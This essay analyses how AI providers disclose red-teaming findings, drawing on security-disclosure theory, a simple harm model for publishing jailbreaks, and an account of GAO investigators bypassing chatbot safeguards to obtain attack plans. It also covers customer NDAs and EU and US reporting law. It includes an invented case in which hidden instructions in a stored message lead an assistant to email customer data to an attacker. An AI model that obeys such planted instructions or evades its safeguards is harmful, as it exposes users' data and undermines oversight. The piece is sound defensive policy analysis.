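A trespasser can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning where it is, so Swire concludes that surveillance benefits from secrecy even under repeated attack. On a language-model platform, a classifier that refuses a request on the spot works like the pit. A system that reviews conversations afterwards works more like the camera, since the attacker may never find out which message exposed them. The provider can tell the public that it monitors accounts without explaining what triggers an investigation.

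Swire expects disclosure to help most when there are many defenders, nobody can warn them without also informing attackers, and nobody can order them all to install a fix. This suggests treating the furniture shop's two findings differently. The provider can repair its own model for every customer at once, so the public can do little about the jailbreak. The email leak could affect thousands of shops that have set up their own tools, and the provider may not know who they are, so a public warning makes much more sense for the leak.

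Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) calls Swire's model "semi-mathematical" because its variables, including how much an attacker learns from each attempt, have no numerical values, only high or low. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), Swire concludes only that both slogans are often wrong.

In his 2001 draft, he also argues that companies with monopoly power and government agencies tend to hide more about their systems than is good for society, because nobody can easily punish them for it. This is a reason to distrust those who usually decide whether to publish. A provider that cites public safety when it withholds a report may be right, but withholding the report also spares it embarrassment.

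### Is AI different from software?

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text, and held back the largest version for fear of misuse. Critics replied with arguments from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own copy to show that holding the model back was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper in response to this debate, arguing that the critics had applied conclusions about software to AI without checking whether they held.

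To judge whether publishing test details helps attackers more than defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe would ask whether attackers could get the knowledge without publication and whether they could use it. For defenders, they would ask how many more people will work on a solution after publication, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to spread.

Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication helps attackers of middling ability the most, because the best attackers would have discovered the method themselves and the worst can't use it. They call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone", and its size depends on what the researcher publishes. A general insight is useful mainly to capable people, while finished code also helps people who could never have written it. A working jailbreak prompt is closer to finished code, so removing the prompt from a report and keeping the description should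 protect against the largest group of new attackers, though it does much less against experts.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research worsens misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason for thinking AI differs from software is that AI misuse often exploits social habits. For example, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone. The scam relied on people's trust in a familiar voice, which no software company can patch.

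This argument is weaker for jailbreaks than for research like GPT-2. A provider can't take back a published text generator, but it can change the classifier on its own servers for every user at once. That makes a jailbreak similar to a flaw in a website, which is about the easiest kind to fix. The comparison fails if the provider has no good fix, or if the model is open-weight, because people who have downloaded it can ignore any later repair.

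Shevlane and Dafoe's question about whether a weakness is "baked into the fundamentals of the system" is therefore more useful here than a general rule about AI. They give the example of a researcher who, in 2003, published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Publishing was normal in the researcher's field, computer security, but locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible, and they had a decent case because the weakness was so hard to fix.

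Researchers also often justify publishing by saying that somebody else will publish the same thing soon. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because everyone in the field could use it. They suggest asking what decision a researcher would want the whole field to make.

### A small model of the harm

Suppose a tester has found a jailbreak and is deciding whether to publish it now or only tell the provider. Early publication causes extra attacks until the provider fixes the problem:

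extra harm = a × h × d

Here *a* is the number of extra attacks per day that publication causes, *h* is the average harm per attack, and *d* is the number of days from publication to the fix.

Publication can also prevent harm. Some attackers may already know the jailbreak and be carrying out *b* attacks a day. If a private report would lead to a fix in *D* days, and publicity reduces this to *d*, publication stops those attacks sooner. It may also warn other developers and customers, which prevents a further amount of harm, *W*:

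harm prevented = b × h × (D − d) + W

Now suppose that publication causes 50 extra attacks a day, that people who already know the jailbreak carry out 5 a day, and that every attack does the same harm. These numbers are invented. Leaving warnings aside, the results are:

| Situation | Days to fix after a private report | Days to fix after publication | Extra attacks | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
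| Quick fix, but the provider would have delayed | 30 | 2 | 100 | 140 |
| Quick fix, and the provider acts at once anyway | 2 | 2 | 100 | 0 |
| No fix for four months | 120 | 120 | 6,000 | 0 |

In the first situation, publishing helps defenders slightly more than attackers, but it would help attackers more if it caused more than 70 extra attacks a day. In the second, the tester could have waited two days for the fix before publishing. A two-day fix is therefore a good argument for publishing only if the provider wouldn't have fixed the problem otherwise.

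When no fix is possible for four months, publication would have to prevent 6,000 attacks through warnings alone to offset the attacks it causes. Even if publicity made the provider finish a month early, at 90 days, publication would still cause 4,500 extra attacks, and the earlier fix would prevent only 150. A warning that described the weakness without including the prompt would probably give customers most of the benefit and cause far fewer attacks.

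Partial fixes can reverse the first result. Suppose the repair on day two stops 90% of the new attackers, and the rest find variations that work for another 60 days. They add 5 attacks a day, or 300 in total, so publication causes about 400 attacks and prevents 140.

Assuming that all attacks do equal harm can bias the answer in the opposite direction. People who find a jailbreak on their own and keep it secret may be more skilled and more dangerous than people who copy one from social media. If each of their attacks did ten times as much harm, the 140 attacks prevented would count as 1,400. But averages aren't much help for biological weapons, because a single successful attack by a copier could outweigh everything else in the calculation.

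### What happened with software flaws

Data exist for software, although most are old. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) describes a study they first published in 2012 on zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before its public disclosure. They had records from 11 million computers that ran products from the security company Symantec. They started from publicly known flaws, identified malicious files that exploited them, and looked up when each file had first appeared on any of these computers. If a file had appeared before the disclosure date, someone had been using the flaw in secret.

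They found 18 such flaws, including 11 not previously known to have been used this way. The secret attacks lasted from 19 days to 30 months, with an average of 312 days. This supports Hobbs, since some attackers already knew about the flaws. But attackers used 15 of the 18 flaws against fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers.

After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Bilge and Dumitras also found that, across the wider set of flaws that attackers had come to exploit, 42% of the exploits appeared within 30 days of disclosure. In terms of the model, *b* was usually small and *a* could be very large.

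The study can't show how much of the rise was due to disclosure, because Bilge and Dumitras had no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret. Some of those attacks might have spread anyway. Vendors often release a patch at the same time as the disclosure, and attackers can find the flaw by studying the patch. The count also covers attacks rather than damage, and an attack on a patched computer does nothing. Still, a rise this large is hard to explain if attackers learn nothing from publication.

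The best evidence for disclosure concerns how quickly vendors fix flaws. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) combined data from CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software flaws, and the security website SecurityFocus. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought patches almost 29 days sooner.

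Shape of Code (2016), a simpler analysis of data that Arora and colleagues had released, is less encouraging. It plots how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 went unpatched and presents the curve as a challenge to the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. Both results could be right. Arora and colleagues found that vendors patch severe flaws faster. If researchers tended to report severe flaws privately, privately reported flaws would appear to be patched sooner in a plain comparison, even if publicity did put pressure on vendors.

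If the 29-day figure is right, publication breaks even when the extra attacks before the fix equal the attacks prevented by the faster fix, or a × d = b × 29. The vendor then has roughly three days to finish the patch if publication multiplies attacks by about ten, and about seven hours if it multiplies them by a hundred. These exact figures don't mean much, because the calculation mixes results from different studies and leaves out the value of warnings. But it does show that fixing a flaw a month sooner can't make up for a very large rise in attacks unless the vendor also patches extremely quickly after publication.

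Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra measured attacks more directly in *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2011), using security alerts from 960 clients of a US security company. Immediate disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach slightly more of the clients, but it slightly reduced the total number of attacks. This reduction favors openness and suggests that disclosure does not always lead to the dramatic increases Bilge and Dumitras found. Attackers had been interested enough in all 18 flaws in that earlier data to exploit them in secret.

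On balance, the software studies support telling the vendor first and setting a date for publication. The prospect of publicity can make the vendor work faster on a fix before any attacker reads the details.

### How fast published jailbreaks spread and get blocked

There is much less evidence for language models. Applying the model above to a jailbreak requires knowing how many people use the jailbreak each day after publication and how many days pass before the provider blocks it. Providers could estimate both from their own logs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that confidentiality agreements prevent the public and policymakers from seeing how quickly companies respond.

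For *Do Anything Now* (2024), Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of them worked about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days. OpenAI evidently wasn't blocking public jailbreaks quickly then. Safeguards have improved a lot since, so these results are a poor guide to 2026.

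More recent tests show that old techniques still work on some products. FAR.AI used mostly public techniques to produce universal jailbreaks for two of the four newest models it tested. Years of publication had apparently led some developers, but not all, to block these techniques. This is a problem for both sides of the argument, because publicity did not make every company act, yet the more careful companies could still defend themselves.

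Private reports can also fail. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the maker of Grok, a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. Full disclosure was supposed to embarrass companies that ignore private reports, but posting this jailbreak would have been very dangerous because it could have gone unfixed for months.

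Jailbreaks may also be getting scarcer and more valuable. The Cognitive Revolution interview compares them to zero-day vulnerabilities and says a determined expert may now need weeks to break the best-defended models. If so, publishing a jailbreak helps attackers more than it did in 2023, when almost anyone could find another.

### What each part of a report gives an attacker

A provider can publish some parts of a report and withhold others. The table lists what reports commonly contain, from least to most useful to an attacker.

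| Content | What an attacker gains | What defenders gain |
|---|---|---|
| Overall success rates | A hint about which product is weakest | A way to compare products and follow changes |
| Classes of attack | A direction to try, usually one already public | Enough to test their own products |
| Examples the provider has fixed | Material for variations, and perhaps an attack on other products | Exact tests that they can repeat |
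| Classifier thresholds and scores | A way to adjust attacks until they pass | A check on how the provider balances safety against false alarms |
| Examples nobody has fixed | A finished attack | What engineers need for the repair |

Success rates are the easiest details to publish. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) present an automated way of attacking AI agents. In their ethics statement, they say they report aggregate results from controlled tests, and they recommend following responsible disclosure when releasing the software. Rates become more useful to attackers as they become more detailed. A criminal could use FAR.AI's prices to decide which of four models to try first, but could also find that out with an afternoon of testing.

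Naming a class of attack, such as requests disguised as fiction, also reveals little if the class is well known. But naming a new class may give attackers the idea they were missing, so the provider should treat a new class like an unfixed example until it has some defence against it.

Examples of attacks that have already been fixed are riskier to publish than they look. Before publishing one, the provider should confirm that variations of it also fail and check whether the original works on competitors' models.

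A classifier's threshold is the score at which it blocks a message. The threshold alone is nearly useless to an attacker who can't see the scores. With both, an attacker could make small changes to a prompt and see how each one affected the score, instead of guessing from refusals. An attacker with a copy of the classifier could do this on their own computer without being detected by the platform's monitoring. Shevlane and Dafoe report a similar problem with Grover, a model that generates fake news. When its creators used a detector to filter out the articles it could recognize, the remaining articles were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe treat this as a reason not to make detectors freely available.

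A provider can explain what its classifier is for without revealing the threshold at which it blocks a request. Anthropic has published long lists of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers are meant to block, such as writing ransomware, and what they are meant to allow, such as analysing logs. Attackers can use the lists to choose which harmless tasks to imitate. But honest programmers need the lists to understand why the model refused them, and outside experts can use them to debate whether Anthropic drew the boundary in the right place.

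By Kerckhoffs's standard, a classifier is poor if it fails as soon as people know its threshold. The provider should fix the classifier and keep the threshold private in the meantime.

The case for secrecy is clearest for prompts that exploit unfixed weaknesses. The platform's engineers need these prompts, and other developers with the same problem might too, but the public can learn that an unfixed weakness exists without seeing the prompt.

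Another reason to keep test questions private, unrelated to attackers, is to stop developers from training on them. Gray Swan has private test items for this reason.

Test questions should stay secret until the testers retire them, even if the questions are harmless and even after the provider has fixed every weakness they revealed. Outsiders can't check whether secret questions are any good, so the testers should publish a few samples and let an independent reviewer see the rest.

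### The covert tests of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini

ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (November 18, 2026) reported that investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, had used the four most popular AI platforms to plan terrorist attacks. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked for the study.

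GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes the tests, which took place that spring. Investigators randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios, a bombing with mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid. All four platforms produced a plan in less than 12 hours, with specific targets and methods. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander, to check whether the plans were viable. Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point, for example by refusing a request or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them with what GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques".

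GAO labeled the platforms A, B, C and D in its report, so readers know that Claude and ChatGPT both failed but not which platform produced which plan. According to ABC News, GAO redacted specific results and information about the models to prevent misuse, and gave its findings to the companies on request. The companies said they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests.

Some of this secrecy does not hurt defenders, since neither the furniture shop nor a safety researcher at a rival company has any use for a bombing plan. GAO also had a fair reason not to name the platforms beside their results. Investigators tested each platform once, and on different tasks, so a ranking would have been nearly meaningless.

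The missing details about the method are a bigger loss for readers. GAO's summary omits the techniques, so a reader can't tell whether FAR.AI's minimum standard covers them. If it does, at least four companies had neglected known attacks. The failure is less surprising and harder to prevent if the techniques took a skilled investigator hours of patient conversation. The 12-hour figure doesn't settle this, because GAO says the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience, and the summary doesn't include how many prompts the investigators sent or how many accounts they lost.

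The model versions matter too, because a customer who read the news in November was probably using a newer model than the one GAO had tested in the spring. Outsiders need the version to judge whether the results still apply, and the prompts to repeat the test.

GAO could have published more at little risk. If the techniques really are common, attackers can find them elsewhere, and naming the types of technique would mainly have helped developers and customers check their own products. The number of prompts and suspended accounts would have shown how much work it took investigators to get past the safeguards. GAO could have kept the prompts and plans private and asked an independent laboratory to rerun the tests on the companies' updated models. The public knows that all four platforms failed in the spring, but must rely mostly on the companies' own claims that they have since improved.

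## What customers are told under a non-disclosure agreement

Businesses that pay for an AI platform can usually learn more about its security than the public can if they sign a non-disclosure agreement. But most of what they receive concerns ordinary computer security, such as who can log in to the provider's servers. Among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, only Microsoft appears to advertise a report customers can download of an outside test of its AI product for weaknesses specific to language models.

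### Letters, summaries and SOC 2 reports

Cloud companies used this arrangement before chatbots became popular. A company hires a security firm to try to break into its systems, usually once a year. The firm writes a full report with steps for repeating each attack, and the company keeps it. Customers get a summary or an attestation letter, which confirms that the test took place.

Some attestations leave out what the testers found. Salesforce passes OpenAI's compliance documents on to its own customers, and Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* (2024) offers an attestation for a test of OpenAI from December 11 to 15, 2023. It covers the tests performed and their scope but no vulnerabilities or findings. Other companies offer more, such as the software firm ioki, which lets customers request a summary that includes the key findings.

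The other standard document is a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines a company's security controls, such as how quickly it closes the accounts of people who leave. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are well designed on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has published its own SOC 2 Type 1 report. In *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025), the auditor restricts the report's use to METR, its customers and partners, and regulators who know enough to understand it. A reader without that knowledge could easily mistake the report for a guarantee. The auditor judged only the design of the controls on August 1, 2025, assumed that METR's cloud host was meeting its own responsibilities, and warned that controls can become inadequate later. METR's decision to publish suggests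 that a SOC 2 report doesn't have to contain anything dangerous.

A SOC 2 report lets customers examine individual controls, and a SOC 3 report is its public summary. According to AWS's *SOC*, Amazon's cloud business requires an NDA for its SOC 2 report but publishes its SOC 3 report, which includes the auditor's opinion.

Neither report is a substitute for red teaming. An auditor may check that a company carries out penetration tests, but doesn't try to jailbreak its chatbot. A provider could have excellent SOC 2 results and a model that is vulnerable to known jailbreaks.

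### What the five companies offer

The table is based on the companies' public portals, help pages and contract terms. Large customers may negotiate more in private.

| Company | Ordinary security | AI red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SOC 2 report, and details of penetration tests on request | No summary for customers mentioned, but public system cards |
| Anthropic | SOC 2 reports on request, no penetration-test summary mentioned | No summary for customers mentioned, but public system cards |
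| Google | SOC 2 report and a penetration-test report | No separate summary mentioned |
| Microsoft | SOC 2 report and penetration-test attestations | An outside assessment of Copilot |
| Amazon | SOC 2 report, no penetration-test summary mentioned | No summary mentioned |

In its security terms for business customers, OpenAI (2024) promises a penetration test at least once a year. Customers who ask can get "summary details" of the tests and learn whether OpenAI has resolved any problems they found. The terms don't mention jailbreaks or AI red teaming. For those, customers have to read OpenAI's system cards. OpenAI says in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it reports outside testers' findings there "where possible and relevant".

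OpenAI's *Trust Portal* offers customers a SOC 2 report for July 2025 to June 2026. The previous one covered only the first half of 2025, because OpenAI was moving from six-month to twelve-month audits. A customer who checked in June 2026 therefore had to rely on an audit that ended almost a year earlier. AWS's SOC 2 reports also cover twelve months, but AWS issues a new one every six months.

Anthropic lists SOC 2 reports and two international certificates, one for information security and one for AI management, and directs customers to its portal for copies. The portal may also hold a penetration-test or red-team summary, but Anthropic doesn't mention one on its help page.

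Google Cloud (2026) publishes a list of the services that its penetration-test report covers. In July 2026, the list showed the Gemini app and the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform as covered, but the entries for "Generative AI on Vertex AI" and "Gemini for Google Cloud" had no mark for penetration testing. Customers can ask Google about the unmarked services, because a blank doesn't prove that Google never tested them. They should also ask whether the tests of the Gemini app included prompt injection, because the list doesn't cover methods.

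Microsoft hired Casaba Security to test nine versions of Copilot, its AI assistant for office work. The testers looked for ordinary software flaws and the ten main risks to language-model applications listed by OWASP, a security nonprofit. Microsoft says it promptly resolved the problems they found. Customers can download the assessment from Microsoft's Service Trust Portal, where the company requires an NDA for some documents and reserves others for administrators and security staff.

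AWS customers can get audit reports and completed security questionnaires through a service called AWS Artifact. AWS's answers to common compliance questions don't mention penetration-test summaries or AI red teaming.

### What a useful summary contains

Google's *Penetration Testing Guidelines*, which apply to its own suppliers, show what an expert buyer asks for. Google asks for the test dates, the effort in person-days, the name of the security firm and the severity of every finding. It also asks for steps to reproduce each finding, which is far more than OpenAI promises its customers. Google doesn't accept an automated scan or a bug bounty in place of a penetration test.

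The furniture shop doesn't need the steps for reproducing attacks, but the rest of Google's list adapts well to an AI platform. A useful summary would contain:

- the dates of the test and the exact versions of the model, system prompt and classifiers
- the parts of the platform that the testers attacked, and whether the safeguards were on
- who the testers were, who paid them and how much access they had
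- the days of expert work and the number of automated attempts
- the classes of attack they tried, including those that failed
- the number of findings at each level of severity
- which findings the provider has fixed, and why it has left any others open
- the results of the retest, including attempts with reworded attacks
- anything the testers left out.

Google accepts a test from the past 12 months, which is too old for a product whose model changes several times a year.

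The number of findings also means little without the effort behind it. Three findings after thirty days of expert work are better news than none after an afternoon. The software company Wolfia advertises that its latest penetration test "closed with zero open findings after remediation", which would be true whether the testers had found two trivial flaws or fifty serious ones. (It offers the report itself under an NDA.)

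The furniture shop may benefit most from learning what the testers left out. If they attacked the assistant with no tools connected, the shop knows that nobody has checked whether its email tool leaks addresses.

### One finding in three versions

Suppose an outside tester finds the email leak in the provider's assistant. The provider writes three versions of the finding. All the details here are invented. This is the internal version, for the engineers:

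> This high-severity finding comes from a test of assistant 3.2 on October 5 to 7, with the output classifier on and the email tool unrestricted. An outside tester with an ordinary customer account found the leak after two days. The tester hid instructions in a message to the shop (full text attached). When a second test customer asked about a late delivery, the assistant emailed that customer's address and order history to the tester. This happened in 14 of 40 attempts. The classifier gave every email a low score (scores and threshold attached). On October 12, engineers restricted the tool to the address on the customer's account. On October 14, they made 200 attempts with the original message and four rewordings, and no data reached the tester. The model still tried to send the data in 61 of those attempts, and the model team has no fix planned.

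The furniture shop gets this version under an NDA:

> This high-severity vulnerability was fixed for the built-in email tool on October 12. Between October 5 and 7, an outside tester with an ordinary customer account hid instructions in a message to a shop that used assistant 3.2. In 14 of 40 attempts, the assistant emailed another customer's address and order history to the tester. The output classifier did not stop these emails. The tool now sends email only to the address on the customer's account, and no data reached the tester in 200 further attempts. The model still follows such instructions about 30% of the time. Customers who have connected other tools that can send data should restrict who those tools can send it to.

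The public version is much shorter:

> Instructions hidden in a stored message could make the assistant email one customer's details to a stranger. The provider fixed this in October by restricting the email tool. The model can still follow hidden instructions, so businesses that connect their own tools should limit where those tools can send data.

The shop doesn't get the tester's message, because it still works on the model and another business may have an unrestricted tool. It doesn't get the classifier's scores or threshold either, because an attacker could use them to adjust an attack until it passed. These are good security reasons, and the shop can protect itself without either detail.

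The customer version also omits that the model team has no fix planned. An attacker would gain a little from knowing this, but the shop would gain more, because it could stop waiting for a better model and restrict its other tools permanently. The provider probably left this out because it looks bad.

The public version omits the 14 in 40 figure. With the email tool restricted, that figure no longer helps anyone attack it, so the likely reason is again embarrassment. Whether to publish the 30% figure is harder to decide, because an attacker could infer from it that a few attempts on some other tool are probably enough. The public version also omits who tested the assistant, for how long and with what access. Those details would help readers judge the test and reveal almost nothing to an attacker.

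Both outside versions keep the warning about other tools, because only the customers can restrict those.

### Questionnaires, contracts and the shop's own tests

Many buyers send vendors a questionnaire before signing a contract. American universities use one called HECVAT, and its fourth version added questions about AI, according to Campus Technology's *Educause HECVAT Vendor Assessment Tool Gets an Upgrade* (2025). The University of Massachusetts advises vendors to keep a completed copy ready. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, publishes another, *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), whose questions correspond to the 243 control objectives in the group's AI Controls Matrix.

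A shared questionnaire lets a customer ask every vendor the same questions. But vendors fill in their own answers, and a question about ordinary security can miss what matters for AI. The Alliance's older cloud questionnaire, which Google answered publicly in 2020, asks whether a company runs network penetration tests at least once a year. A vendor could truthfully answer yes without ever having tried a prompt injection. The vendor questionnaire in GLACIS (2026) pairs traditional topics with their AI counterparts, such as penetration testing with AI red teaming, and access policies with limits on what the model can do.

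With the provider's summary in hand, the furniture shop can ask sharper questions than a standard form contains:

- Has the model or a classifier changed since the test?
- Did the testers connect a tool that can send data out of the platform?
- Which serious findings are still open, and what should the shop switch off until the provider fixes them?

The shop could use OpenAI's requirements for its own suppliers as a starting point for contract terms. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) requires companies that provide it with online services to arrange outside penetration tests every year and share executive summaries under an NDA. Suppliers have 60 days to fix serious vulnerabilities that affect OpenAI's data, or must promptly explain the remaining risk and what they are doing about it. They must report a suspected security incident within 48 hours and give advance notice of any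 change that could reasonably affect the security of their service.

OpenAI's 2024 security terms for customers don't include the 60-day deadline or the advance notice. The shop should ask for both, along with a new test summary for each major model, and should specify that the notice covers changes to the model or its classifiers. Customers' addresses could leak throughout the 60 days, so the provider should have to warn the shop about a serious unfixed finding within a few days. A small shop will probably have to accept standard terms, but a bank may have enough bargaining power to change them.

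Even a very good summary can't cover the customer's own setup. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Penetration Test Asks Questions About Copilot Access to SharePoint Online* (2025) discusses an outside test of Copilot's access to SharePoint, where many companies keep their documents. Administrators can limit what Copilot reads through document permissions and other settings, but these are "worthless unless implemented". Microsoft says that a prompt injection in Copilot can reach only the data that the user can reach, but this limit offers much less protection in an office where everyone can open the payroll file.

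The shop should therefore test its own assistant, using invented customer records, to see whether text in a stored message can trigger any of the assistant's tools. It needs written permission first. A 2025 copy of OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers from bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations", and this ban could cover a well-meant test.

### How much secrecy an NDA provides

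Under the terms in Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report*, readers may use the OpenAI compliance documents available there only to evaluate OpenAI's services for their own company. They can't share the documents with outsiders without OpenAI's consent unless the law requires it. If the furniture shop learned of an unfixed leak under terms like these, it could switch off the email tool but couldn't show its own customers the evidence. It also couldn't compare findings with another shop that used a different provider.

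The terms exempt anything that readers work out independently. If the shop finds the leak through its own test, this NDA doesn't prevent the shop from warning people, though its other contracts might. That is another good reason for the shop to run its own tests.

A buyer can still compare vendors by signing an NDA with each of them, but the reports would come from different testers using different methods, and the buyer would need an expert to interpret them. The public scorecard that Sima introduced avoids this problem by grading every model from A to F on the same kinds of test. The grades allow comparison without revealing the prompts, but a shop can't use them to decide which of its tools to restrict.

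Providers can fairly reply that public disclosure also informs attackers. But an NDA does little to stop criminals, who are willing to break a contract. AWS gives access to its reports through an account that is free to create, and Microsoft's portal accepts trial subscriptions.

Reports also leak without any criminal involvement. Kratos SecureInfo's *Microsoft Azure Commercial Cloud Penetration Test Report* (2018) is labelled "Company Sensitive and Proprietary" on every page but is on the public website of an unrelated company. On the OpenAI Developer Community forum, a customer who had read an early SOC 2 report described its controls as "very light" and said it covered only three months.

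AWS tries to discourage leaks of its SOC 2 reports. It records who downloads them, according to AWS re:Post's *Share SOC Type 2 report with clients*, and watermarks each copy with the customer's account, according to Revenera's *Where can users find Amazon Web Services (AWS) security documents?*. A watermark can help identify who leaked a report, but it can't undo the leak.

A provider with thousands of customers should write its summaries assuming that attackers will read them. If a summary would be safe for attackers to read, there is little security reason to keep it under an NDA. The main exception is an urgent warning about an unfixed weakness, because even a few days of partial secrecy may give customers time to switch off the affected feature.

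The provider could let customers or their advisers study the full report in a reading room, without taking a copy. This suits a bank with its own security team, but the furniture shop is unlikely to have anyone to send. An independent attestation would help more customers. An outside assessor would read the full report and state publicly whether the summary includes every serious finding and describes the fixes accurately, much as a SOC 3 report gives the public an auditor's opinion.

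The assessor's opinion would be most useful if the provider had to publish it whatever it said, because a company that chooses which reviews to publicize will prefer the flattering ones. Google invited the firm Coalfire to examine its AI practices and announced the result under a headline that included the word "mature" (Manfra and Godfrey, in *Coalfire evaluates Google Cloud AI*). An outside assessment of an AI platform doesn't have to stay private. Google also hired the security firm NCC Group to review its Private AI Compute system, and NCC Group published the report by Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025).

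### Reasons that have little to do with attackers

In *Now Available* (August 2024), Microsoft employee tannerbriggs announced a guide to assessing the risks of Copilot. One reader complained that downloading it meant accepting an NDA, which not everyone has the authority to do. Another defended Microsoft on commercial grounds, asking why a company should share deeper knowledge of its products with everyone, including competitors. That argument would apply even if no criminal read the guide.

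Protecting trade secrets is a legitimate commercial reason for a non-disclosure agreement. A provider may have spent years on its classifiers and testing software, and a detailed report could help a rival copy them. But OpenAI's terms on the Salesforce site describe all the OpenAI material there as confidential information and trade secrets, so readers can't tell from the label which passages are sensitive.

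Liability is another reason. If the furniture shop's customers sue over leaked addresses, a dated report showing that the provider knew about the leak and did nothing would be strong evidence against the provider. Reading the report creates a similar risk for the shop, which could no longer plead ignorance if it left the email tool on. Lawyers also worry that saying "We fixed the leak" could lead to a claim if the leak comes back, so they may prefer vaguer wording that is less useful to customers.

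Some companies have their lawyers commission the test. In the United States and many other countries, legal privilege can protect confidential communications with lawyers from disclosure in court, and American law also gives some protection to documents prepared for a lawsuit. Neither protection covers a routine security test just because a lawyer ordered it. Giving a privileged report to customers can end the protection, so a provider that relies on privilege has a strong reason to share nothing. It could reduce this problem by having engineers write a separate factual summary for customers, while the lawyers keep their advice about who might sue confidential.

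Of the reasons for keeping findings confidential, companies are least likely to admit to protecting their reputation. A provider that reports 40 serious findings and has fixed them all may still look worse than a competitor that barely tested its product. This is unfair to honest providers, and a common reporting format that included how much testing each provider did would help them.

A customer can often tell these motives apart by asking how long the provider plans to withhold a passage. The security reason for hiding an attack usually weakens once the provider has fixed the flaw and checked that variations of the attack fail, while embarrassment and legal risk can last for years. The provider could mark each redaction with its reason and a date for reviewing it. The furniture shop could then accept the removal of a prompt but challenge the removal of a success rate.

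## What regulators, outside reviewers and the public are told

Governments can demand more from a provider than a small shop can, since the shop has to accept the provider's standard terms. The European Union and California make the largest AI developers report on the dangers of their most capable models, and New York will do so from January 2027. Developers also let a few outside organizations read material that the public can't see, and the public relies on their judgment.

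The laws are mainly about catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon, so none of them would require the provider to tell a regulator that a tester had found the furniture shop's email leak. If a real customer's address leaked in Europe, data-protection law would usually require the shop to report it within 72 hours, but a finding from a test with invented customers can stay private.

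### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models most strictly when they have "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to carry out and document adversarial testing. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

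The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, but Meta declined. A provider that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

A company that signs the Code's safety chapter gives the AI Office a Model Report for each new model by the time the model goes on the market. If the company needs longer, it can send an interim version and finish the report within 15 business days. It must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It can redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it.

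The Model Report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples let officials check how the company judged the answers, which matters because automated judges disagree widely about what counts as a successful attack. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified.

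The public gets much less. The company publishes a summary of the Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

After a serious incident, the Code gives a company two days to send a first report if critical infrastructure has been disrupted, five days for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

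### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main reporting rules to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year. These companies must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarizing their risk assessments and describing how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require any particular test, so a company has to red-team its model only if its own framework commits it to that.

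Companies send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A jailbreak that a red team finds before anyone is hurt would not usually count as a critical safety incident.

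New York's RAISE Act, as amended, mostly copies California's law. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed the ban. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, who will have 72 hours to report an incident.

| | What the authority receives | What the public receives | What companies may withhold from the public |
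|---|---|---|---|
| EU (Code of Practice) | The full Model Report at launch, with updates | A summary, where necessary | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
| California | Summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports within 15 days | A framework, and a report with each new model | Trade secrets, and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
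| New York (from 2027) | Incident reports within 72 hours | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California |

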